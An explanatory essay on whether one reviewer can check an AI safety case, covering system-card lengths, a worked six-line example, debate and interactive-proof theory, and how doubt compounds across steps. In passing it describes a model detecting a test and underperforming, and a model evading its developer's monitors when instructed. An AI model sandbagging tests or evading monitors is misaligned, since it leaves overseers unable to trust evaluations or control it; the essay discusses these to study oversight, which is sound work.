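# Can one person check the argument that an AI system is safe?

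## The question, and what checking a safety argument involves

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system use evidence to argue, step by step, that it is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and makers of aircraft and self-driving cars write them. The practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, developers in many industries had shown that a system was safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave developers no reason to think about the safety of the whole system, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). A safety case is one type of assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system has some critical property, such as safety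 or security.

Developers of the most capable AI systems have taken up the idea of a safety case in the last few years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies. The public mostly gets a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, or a risk report, in which the developer argues how much danger its systems pose. Some of these documents run to hundreds of pages, and someone has to use them to decide whether to release a model. Can one person check the argument before that decision? If several people each check a part, what is lost?

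The UK Ministry of Defence, whose definition both papers build on, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case. The definition doesn't specify who must be able to understand the case. In Buhl and colleagues' description, the developer writes the case, a reviewer judges whether the argument holds, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. The reviewer and the decision-maker are sometimes the same body. The system counts as unsafe until the argument convinces them that it is safe.

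### A case in six lines

Suppose a company wants to release a model, M, and worries that criminals will use it to break into computer networks. A very short safety case might go like this:

1. Top-level claim: M is safe enough to offer to the public through a website for the next twelve months.
2. Claim: M cannot break into a well-defended company network.
3. Evidence for line 2: in 200 attempts on a practice network, M never got in.
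4. Claim: nobody will make M much better at this within twelve months.
5. Evidence for line 4: a forecast by the company's staff, from how much earlier models gained after release.
6. Step: if lines 2 and 4 are true, M will not break into such a network in the next twelve months, so line 1 is true.

A claim is a statement that the reader has to accept for the argument to work, and the top-level claim is the one the decision depends on. Line 6 is a step, which is the reasoning that leads from one or more lines to another. The company has not written down two other steps, from line 3 to line 2 and from line 5 to line 4. Feakins and colleagues object to this kind of gap in a published framework for AI safety cases, which includes evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

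A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For example, M may have detected the test and underperformed, in which case line 3 would still be true but line 2 would be unsupported. The practice network may be harder to enter than a real one. Somebody may release a tool in month three that makes the staff's forecast worthless.

Real cases have the same parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, and its argument about sabotage by the company's own models has four numbered claims. Claim 1 concerns what to expect given earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them. Claim 2 is that tests of the model's behaviour found no dangerous, consistently held goals. Claim 3 is that the model could not have undermined those tests, which addresses an obvious defeater of claim 2. Claim 4 is that the model has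 limited ability to reason out of sight or carry out long tasks. The four claims take up about sixteen pages, and much of the evidence is in a separate system card.

### Three ways for an argument to be small

People who want a safety argument that one person can check usually want it to be small. "Small" can mean that the argument has few pages, takes little time to check, or leaves few things to take on trust.

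The trusted base of a check is everything the check relies on but does not test. For the six lines above, it includes the assumptions that the test log is truthful, that the practice network resembles real ones, and that the M in the test is the M on the website. A reader can finish the case in under a minute but must take nearly all of it on trust. If the company attached the full record of every attempt, at forty pages each, the case would grow by 8,000 pages and take some weeks longer to check, but its trusted base would shrink because the reader could see what M actually did. The length of an argument also doesn't determine how long it takes to check. A specialist can need a week to check one page of mathematics, while a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) can get through a proof far too long for anyone to read.

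The same trade-off appears in published documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, includes an update on alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The update is on pages 42 to 44 and takes about four minutes to read, but the argument it updates is in another document. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", and it refers readers to its August Risk Report for the reasons. That report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

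OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a seven-point safety overview of under a thousand words. One sentence reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which the new model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That sentence takes ten seconds to read, but accepting it as evidence of safety means trusting that the tasks resemble real use, that the flagging method catches what it should, and that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. Two points later, OpenAI itself gives a reason to doubt this evidence, reporting that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to.

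An outside reader cannot check some of the trusted base, however many hours they spend. Anthropic withheld an entire appendix of the February report, along with some details of how it protects its models from theft.

### How long the documents are

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, had 319 pages at launch and has 317 in its corrected edition. Its text comes to about 582,000 characters, or roughly 97,000 words if a word and the space after it take six characters. Reading that would take about 7 hours at 238 words a minute, a common estimate for adults reading English non-fiction. Assuming 500 words a page would give about 11 hours, which is too high because the average page holds only about 300 words, and charts and tables fill much of the rest. The table gives the same calculation for four documents of 2026.

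| Document | Pages | Words (approx.) | Hours to read once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 317 | 97,000 | 6.8 |
| Anthropic, card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | 210 | 65,000 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic, risk report, February | 104 | 41,000 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, card for GPT-6 Astra, September | web page | 41,000 | 2.9 |

The August Risk Report would take a little over five hours to read if its pages are as full as February's. Reading Anthropic's whole argument about Fable 5.1 requires both that report and the September card, which would take about ten hours in total.

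These figures allow no time for studying a chart, following a reference or working out what a test measured. Spending ten minutes on each page of the June card to do this would add another 53 hours. But 101 of the card's 317 pages have little to do with whether the model is dangerous. These are the chapters on the model's welfare and general capabilities, and the appendix. Reading the rest without those stops would take about four and a half hours.

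Experienced readers skip more than that. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews these cards, planned to gloss over whatever had changed little since three earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026) covered the next release in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, with the stated approach of focusing on what was new. This saves hours and makes sense for somebody who remembers the earlier cards, but it adds to the trusted base, because the reader now relies on the old sections having been right and still applying to a more capable model.

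### Reading, checking and understanding

Reading the whole document is the least a reviewer might do, but it does catch some errors. When Anthropic published the June card, the executive summary rated alignment risk "low" and the body rated it "very low". These are different ratings on the company's own scale, and the move from one to the other was among the main findings of the September card. Anyone who read both passages carefully could have spotted the mismatch without any expertise. Anthropic corrected the summary sixteen days after publication.

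Checking that the steps follow is a separate task, in which the reviewer accepts the evidence and asks whether it supports the conclusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed one section of the February report, where Anthropic argues that there is very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR also saw material that Anthropic did not make public. The section is only five pages long and takes eight minutes to read, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

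Checking that the evidence is sound usually takes access that a reader does not have. The February report lists classifiers that block help with biological weapons in real time among the protections on Anthropic's stronger models. In August it came out that those classifiers had not run on 133 million conversations with the company's contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone reading the report in February could have followed every step from the classifiers to the risk rating and had no way of learning this. To find out, someone would have had to think to ask about contractors and look at the system's logs.

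A reviewer may also understand why the conclusion holds, which is easy to confuse with having checked it. A reviewer who understands the six-line case, unlike one who has only ticked each line, can work out what would overturn it. If M gets a new tool in month three, that reviewer knows that line 4 is in doubt and that the 200 old attempts no longer settle line 2. Buhl and colleagues build some of this into a sample case, which allows for a set amount of improvement after release and requires the developer to write a new case once the model has gained more than that. People can also understand an argument without checking it. Plenty of them could explain how Anthropic's four claims about sabotage fit together without knowing whether the tests behind claim 2 were any good.

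### Why one person

Someone has to answer for the decision, even when a board or regulator makes it, because those bodies are made up of people. A person in that position who has checked nothing is relying on other people's signatures, so it matters what those people were signing.

Three specialists might each check part of the six-line argument. A security tester examines the 200 attempts and agrees that M cannot break into a well-defended network. A forecaster finds the estimate in line 5 reasonable. A product manager confirms that line 1 describes the release correctly. All three are right, but the argument is still bad. Line 2 covers only well-defended networks, while line 1 makes M available to anyone with a browser, including someone who wants to attack a small clinic that has not updated its server in years. The mistake is in line 6, which none of the specialists checked. One person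 reading all six lines has a fair chance of noticing it, but in a real document the two claims involved could be two hundred pages apart.

Feakins and colleagues similarly object to proposals to write separate safety cases for separate stages of an AI system's development, such as a "pretraining safety case" for the first and largest stage of training. They argue that the stages affect one another and that a safety case is valuable because it covers the system as a whole. They also warn of what engineers call paper safety, where a safety case only rubber-stamps a decision.

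The opposing view is that no modern safety decision depends on one reader, or needs to. Engineers outside AI would mostly take this for granted. Their safety cases can be long, covering both the whole system and its components, and are revised until the system goes out of service, so there is no single point at which one person could read the complete case. Nobody expects the person who approves an aircraft to redo the metal fatigue calculations. AI developers also spread the work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April with some passages withheld from the public. An internal team assigned to attack the argument had already seen the withheld text, as had other technical staff and some outside reviewers.

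This view seems plainly right about evidence. A biologist with one hour will judge a biology result better than a generalist with seven. But the record of other industries supports it less than one might hope. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. They also cite critics who hold that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or review. The view also has trouble with line 6. If the work is divided, someone still has to check that the pieces add up to the top-level claim, and handing that job to three more specialists brings the same problem back. Whoever does it needn't repeat the tests but does need to know what each piece established and what it left out. For Fable 5.1, that means finding those things in a 210-page card and a 186-page report.

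## What theory says about checking a long argument without reading all of it

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but checking that 89 and 97 do takes one multiplication. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems need, is largely about gaps like this. Its rough standard for a manageable amount of work is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find.

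Safety cases also rely on checking being faster than writing, since a developer may spend months producing one and a reviewer has days or hours. But a checker has to read all of an ordinary proof, because a single error could be anywhere in it. Theorists have spent forty years working out when a checker can read less.

### Proofs that a checker can sample

In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. The checker should accept a valid statement and reject an invalid one with high probability, as Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). The checker picks its questions partly at random, so a prover defending a false statement cannot prepare for them all. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a polynomial-time checker can verify in this way any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory, even one that runs for exponentially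 many steps. The problems such computations can solve make up the class PSPACE, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is much larger.

The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem dates from the same decade and concerns a written proof. For any problem in NP, the prover can rewrite the proof in a special code that lets a checker test it by reading just three bits chosen at random. Each test exposes a false proof only some fixed fraction of the time, so the checker repeats it to become more confident. The code is essential because an ordinary proof can be wrong in one line out of a million, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. In the encoded version, any attempt to prove a false statement has errors throughout the text.

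Both results require an exact claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the checker needs the code of a procedure that could verify the answer. For most questions about AI safety, the final authority is human judgement, which a checker can consult but cannot write out as a program. Computer scientists call something like this a black box or an oracle. Both theorems are false for computations that can consult a black box. Chen and colleagues give the intuition behind a recent impossibility proof, which is that the checker has to check every one of the black box's answers if the outcome depends on all of them being right. Nobody knows, also, how to encode a 317-page system card so that a mistake in it shows up in many places.

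### Seventeen million steps

Debate avoids the problem of the black box by adding a second prover with the opposite interest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems, in which two systems argue before a human judge. Debate works best on a long calculation.

Suppose a program runs for 17 million steps. Alice says it finishes with the number 42,117, and Bob says it does not. The judge has no time to run the program but knows how it starts and what a single step does.

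The judge asks Alice for the full contents of the program's memory after step 8,500,000, and asks Bob whether her answer is right. If Bob says no, the dispute is in the first half, since they agree on how the program starts. If Bob says yes, the dispute is in the second half, since they still disagree about the end. Either way, the judge has a stretch of 8.5 million steps with an agreed start and a disputed end, and repeats the question at its midpoint. After ten rounds about 16,600 steps are left, after twenty there are at most 17, and after 25 there is one. The judge carries out that step and sees who was right.

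If 42,117 is correct and Alice gives true midpoints, Bob ends up disputing a correct step. If 42,117 is wrong, Bob can always choose a stretch with a true start and a false end, which must contain a bad step. When only one step is left, that step is the bad one.

In a faster version, Alice writes down the whole calculation at once and Bob points to the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge then has to read. For a calculation made of 17 million simple logic gates, the judge reads 28 bits: 25 to find the gate Bob is pointing to, one for the output Alice claimed for it, and two for its inputs.

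So the argument becomes tiny in reading and in hours. What the judge takes on trust is another matter, because the method works only under these conditions:

- Alice and Bob accept the same starting point and the same exact rule for a step.
- The rule leaves nothing to chance. If steps involve randomness, Alice can choose the "random" outcomes so that each one looks plausible and the final result is wildly improbable.
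- Alice can write down the state of the calculation at any midpoint, and cannot change it after Bob has picked a half.
- Bob can tell which midpoints are false. In general this means being able to run the whole program.
- Bob wants to expose Alice and has not agreed to help her.
- The judge gets the last step right.

The judge's 25 rounds don't test whether Bob is able or willing, so Bob is now part of the trusted base. The judge also learns almost nothing about why the answer is 42,117, and could not say what the answer would be if somebody changed the program.

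### What the second debater adds

A polynomial-time judge with one adviser can settle NP questions, because the adviser can give the judge a proof to check. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two debaters, if the debaters play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

In the board game Go, with a limit on the number of turns, a proof that Black wins from some position would have to cover every reply White could make, then every reply to Black's next move, and so on. But if two perfect players play on from that position, a novice can count the score at the end and know who had the winning position. The novice doesn't need to examine the other possible games, because both players had an incentive to choose their best moves.

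The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. They base their practical hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say needs testing in each setting. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the PSPACE guarantee is the wrong thing to focus on and that research on supervising stronger systems should centre on learning. This seems right, at least in that a proof that an honest winning strategy exists helps little if no training method finds the strategy.

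Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) address a more basic worry about how much computation debate requires. In the original scheme, the honest side might need exponentially many steps to win. In their "doubly-efficient" version, the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. However, the debaters must be able to write out an argument so complete that a patient human could check every line, whereas the original scheme was meant to handle arguments too long for anyone to write down.

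The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of opinion, so Alice states a probability, say 75%, that a human rater would find a given study flawed. If Bob disputes that figure, he can stop the debate there. The judge then puts that one question to human raters, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them agree. The review can be any length, but its conclusion must not swing much when people's answers shift slightly. The number of judgements is fixed but large. With the paper's constants, and a conclusion that shifts by no more than the raters' answers do, settling the one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers. The authors also checked the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant, using different constants. The theorem describes how the work grows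 and can't be used to decide how many raters a real review needs.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob has to know where the mistake is. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that a dishonest debater can often arrange for Bob not to know. They had been running debates between people, and the dishonest side kept arriving at the same trick, which goes roughly as follows:

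1. Take the answer that you have to defend, which may be false.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something that an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Do the same again, many times.

If the answer is wrong and the argument has ten such subclaims, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. So the argument almost certainly contains a false statement, and a few substantial false statements are enough to defend nearly anything. But neither the debater who built the argument nor the opponent knows which statements are false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

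One example of the problem uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Two debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which quickly shows that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none. At least one of those two claims is false. The honest debater knows this but cannot say which, because anyone who could reliably pick the half containing a factor could keep halving the range until only the factor was left, and no known method finds the factors of such numbers efficiently. The dishonest debater can raise the same objection to the honest proof, saying that it surely has a bad step but nobody can tell where.

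The halving method fails for the same reason. Suppose Bob knows from some shortcut that the 17-million-step program must finish with an even number, so he knows 42,117 is wrong. When Alice gives a midpoint, he can't tell whether it is correct without running 8.5 million steps, so he can only guess. His chance of guessing right in every round is less than one in 16 million. In nearly all of these debates, the judge would check a step, find it correct and side with Alice.

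Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust claims that are as hard to check as factoring, so the RSA example itself would not fool anyone for long. They are concerned because they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, and a single error can invalidate them. A judge who samples steps will find that they are always right in an honest argument and almost always right in an obfuscated one.

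They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking branches at random would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They also believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. A developer could write an obfuscated argument in good faith by compiling two hundred pages of claims that each seemed likely.

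### Putting odds on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. Bob no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The procedure is:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the claim.
2. Alice bets that Bob's number is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
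3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different number for the claim from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains in proportion to the difference, or loses if the bet was in the wrong direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round starts from Bob's number for it. The stakes rise each round, and in the last round a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new numbers.

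Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its subclaims, and exactly one is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob can consistently give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the whole argument fails. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's 90% is probably too low, but only by ten points. If Alice repeats this one level down, the error shrinks to about one point. She earns very little because she has no large error to bet on.

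A dishonest Bob could do the same to an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still give each one a probability of 90% and deny the conclusion, and again no number is off by more than ten points. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10, because if each part has a 10% chance of being wrong, the errors can be arranged so that one part is always wrong.

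Their main theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of breaking up the question, then Alice earns at least a certain positive amount on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy, honest or not, some Bob with somewhat more computing power can hold Alice's average earnings to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions Alice answers correctly. So to earn more, Alice has to be right more often. Only the first half needs stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, the procedure rejects it, even when it is true.

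The theorem has several limitations. Its guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one, such as whether to release a model. The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses a construction that nobody can carry out, because it requires the true answers, so training would have to find Bob some other way. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor that reaches about a billion when Alice splits a claim into ten parts. The theorem also does not establish that the arguments people care about have stable versions. Barnes, commenting under Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), was impressed by the technical work but did not think that it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are.

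The paper is itself a long argument that people had to check. The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error that came from its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as authors.

### How much reading is unavoidable

Those three and Brown-Cohen later simplified the procedure. In the version Li, Xun and colleagues published in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Alice breaks a claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a part at random for the next round. After a set number of rounds, a human judges the part they have reached. Bob never has to know which parts are false. The guarantee now holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other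 does.

Their measure of sensitivity turns out to be the same ρ, which is simple to calculate. Each part of the argument gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight of all the parts that satisfies this condition is ρ. If Bob picks a part at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of landing on an error in a false argument.

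Suppose that Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 4. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of the 17 by checking a single paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, it is false if even one of them doesn't. Each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and Bob might as well check them all. If the claim needs the support of all 99 papers, ρ is 99.

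The gap widens when the parts have parts of their own. If each statement splits into 99 parts, over three levels, there are 970,299 statements at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at each level, one run of the debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64, and about 190 runs catch it with 95% probability. The human makes one judgement per run. If every level needs all of its parts, the minimum for one run falls to one time in 970,299.

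Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure can do much better. If a checker can use human judgement only by asking a person questions, the number of questions needed is on the order of ρ raised to the power of the number of levels, even when an honest Bob helps and the whole argument is visible. For an argument that needs every part, this is about as many questions as there are statements at the bottom, so the checker has to read everything. Of all the theorems, this one comes closest to answering whether a long safety argument can have a short check. It can if the argument would survive a fair number of mistakes. The bound does not account for the fact that an experienced reviewer has a good idea of where mistakes usually are.

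An argument that robust may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able systems with proper incentives, one of which tells the truth. They designed proofs with a single prover that work as long as the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. If the result holds with 1% of the answers wrong, the checker asks people about a hundred questions, ignoring some slowly growing factors. They suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

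### The judge in the theorems

All of this work on debate models human judgement as a black box that returns yes or no, and most of it treats the answer as correct by definition. The 2023 version also allows for noise, so raters may give different answers. It does not allow for raters who are all wrong in the same way, an error that majority votes do not help with. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023 and again in the prover-estimator paper.

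Irving and colleagues were concerned from the start that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also noted that a debate covers only one line of argument, which may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Finally, they asked whether a person could follow a debate of 100 statements while understanding only three at a time. In theory that is enough, just as an amateur can referee a Go game by checking that each move is legal, but they doubted that people who understood so little of the debate at once would judge as reliably.

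*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead treats the human as a checker who may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person gets the check wrong. Both rates have to be supplied for each application, and only experiments with human judges can measure them.

### Claims without an exact statement

In a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, the researcher Jacob Pfau said the best one could hope for is a proof that a model obeys a specification on any input. Nobody has such a specification for most of what a safety case has to show. In the six-line case for the model M, the theorems apply fairly well to line 3, which reports that M never got into the practice network in 200 attempts. If the company defines "got in" exactly and fixes the log in advance, a judge can settle a dispute about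 any attempt by reading its record. But "never" depends on all 200 records being right, so ρ is 200 and sampling saves no work. If the company claimed only that M got in fewer than 20 times, the claim would be much less reassuring but much easier to check, because at least 20 records would have to be wrong for it to be false, and ρ would fall to 10.

The other lines are harder to state precisely. Line 2 is about "a well-defended company network", and reasonable security engineers would disagree about which networks qualify. Line 4 is a prediction about what other people will do over the next twelve months, so Alice and Bob have no finished calculation to divide up. "Safe enough", in line 1, depends on how much risk someone will accept. Anthropic's claim that its tests found no dangerous, consistently held goals in a model is also hard to state precisely, because nobody has an exact test for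 whether a model has a goal.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the rest. Somebody would still have to combine the proofs with the debated parts. In Li and colleagues' procedure, everyone first agrees on the rule for drawing the conclusion from the parts, and a human can easily see that the rule is sound. Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater challenge that step too, but the challenge ends in a judge's opinion about whether the parts support the conclusion. In the six-line case, the rule is line 6, which contained the mistake.

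## How doubt adds up across the pieces of an argument

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them have to be right, and reviewers are 99% sure of each. If an error in one step makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance that the whole argument is right is the product of the separate chances:

P(all right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For these 100 steps, that comes to about 37%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, a reader needs to be about 99.95% sure of each step, which is a 1 in 2,000 chance of error.

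In practice errors are often related, because the same team wrote the steps from the same data. If nobody knows how they are related, there is still a lower limit:

P(all right) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here each d is the chance that a step is wrong, and a negative result counts as zero. For the 100 steps, the lower limit is zero. The chance that every step is right would be that low if no two errors ever occurred together, because then some step would always be wrong. It could be as high as 99% if the steps only ever fail together, for example because they all use the same mislabelled data file. When the doubts are small, the two formulas nearly agree, and 99.95% confidence in each step gives a lower limit of 95% as well.

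### Chains and parallel support

Adding a necessary step to a chain can only lower confidence in the conclusion, while a second, separate reason for the conclusion can raise it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give an example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, a report on their own method for building and checking assurance cases. Reviewers must judge the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes them 95% confident of this, and an automatic analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

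A shared assumption removes most of this gain. Suppose both methods rely on the same description of the program, which has a 2% chance of being wrong, and both fail if it is. The combined doubt is then about 2.2%, more than four times what it would be if the methods failed independently. If the two methods always fail together, the second adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%. In the six-line case, automated tests and a team of human testers both fail if the model M is deliberately underperforming, so they are not fully separate reasons to think that M cannot break into a company network.

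Bloomfield and Rushby also show how much depends on the way the pieces fit together. They take a conclusion with three supporting claims, at 90%, 85% and 80%, and get these results:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how their errors are related | at least 55% |
| All are necessary, with independent errors | 61% |
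| All are necessary, and the second and third rise to 89% and 95% if the earlier ones are true | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they fail together | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, with independent errors | 99.7% |

A reviewer who has read only one of the three claims cannot tell which row applies.

### Spot checks and pairs

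Suppose that 10 of an argument's 1,000 pieces are faulty and a reviewer checks 50 at random. Each faulty piece has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A reviewer who recognises every fault in the sample therefore finds at least one about 40% of the time. That falls to about 22% if the reviewer recognises only half of them.

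Even if the reviewer recognized every faulty piece they checked, they would have to check about 260 pieces to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one piece were faulty, they would have to check 950. Finding no faults in a sample is also weak evidence that the argument is sound, since an argument with 57 faulty pieces would still pass a check of 50 pieces about one time in twenty.

Checking each piece separately misses how the pieces affect one another. An argument with 100 pieces has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and checking them all at ten minutes each would take 825 hours. If ten reviewers take ten pieces each, nobody sees both pieces in 4,500 of those pairs. The pieces in most of these pairs are probably unrelated, but a reviewer needs to know something about both to be sure. The mistake in the six-line case was in such a pair, lines 1 and 2.

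### When the argument is less certain than its conclusion

Some safety arguments end in a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is only the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

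A one in a thousand chance of a flaw in an argument is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also looked at a 1999 analysis of whether a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, could create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. The analysis took about 30 steps to reach its estimate that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%.

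The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. The argument took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but the gap still shows that experts can miss a flaw in such an argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, for a black-hole disaster there. Probably no human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

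An unknown error could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and it can rise by much more. The harder problem is choosing a value for P(X | not A), because a bad argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's number should stand, the estimate in the worked case is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

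The same calculation matters for AI at much less extreme odds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case is unfinished, but its top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. If the finished case had a 1% chance of being flawed, and harm were 1% likely if it was flawed, the possibility of a flaw would add another 1 in 10,000 to the risk. The chance of harm given a flaw could easily be higher than 1% for AI, because developers write these cases when they already know of a plausible way for the harm to happen.

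A second argument helps if it does not depend on the first. The analysis Mangano co-wrote had three arguments in sequence. The first was that any black holes would evaporate almost immediately. The last, in case the others failed, was that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an everyday version of this difficulty. An author has carefully checked every statement in a book and so believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and writes in the preface that this one surely does too. All of these beliefs seem reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

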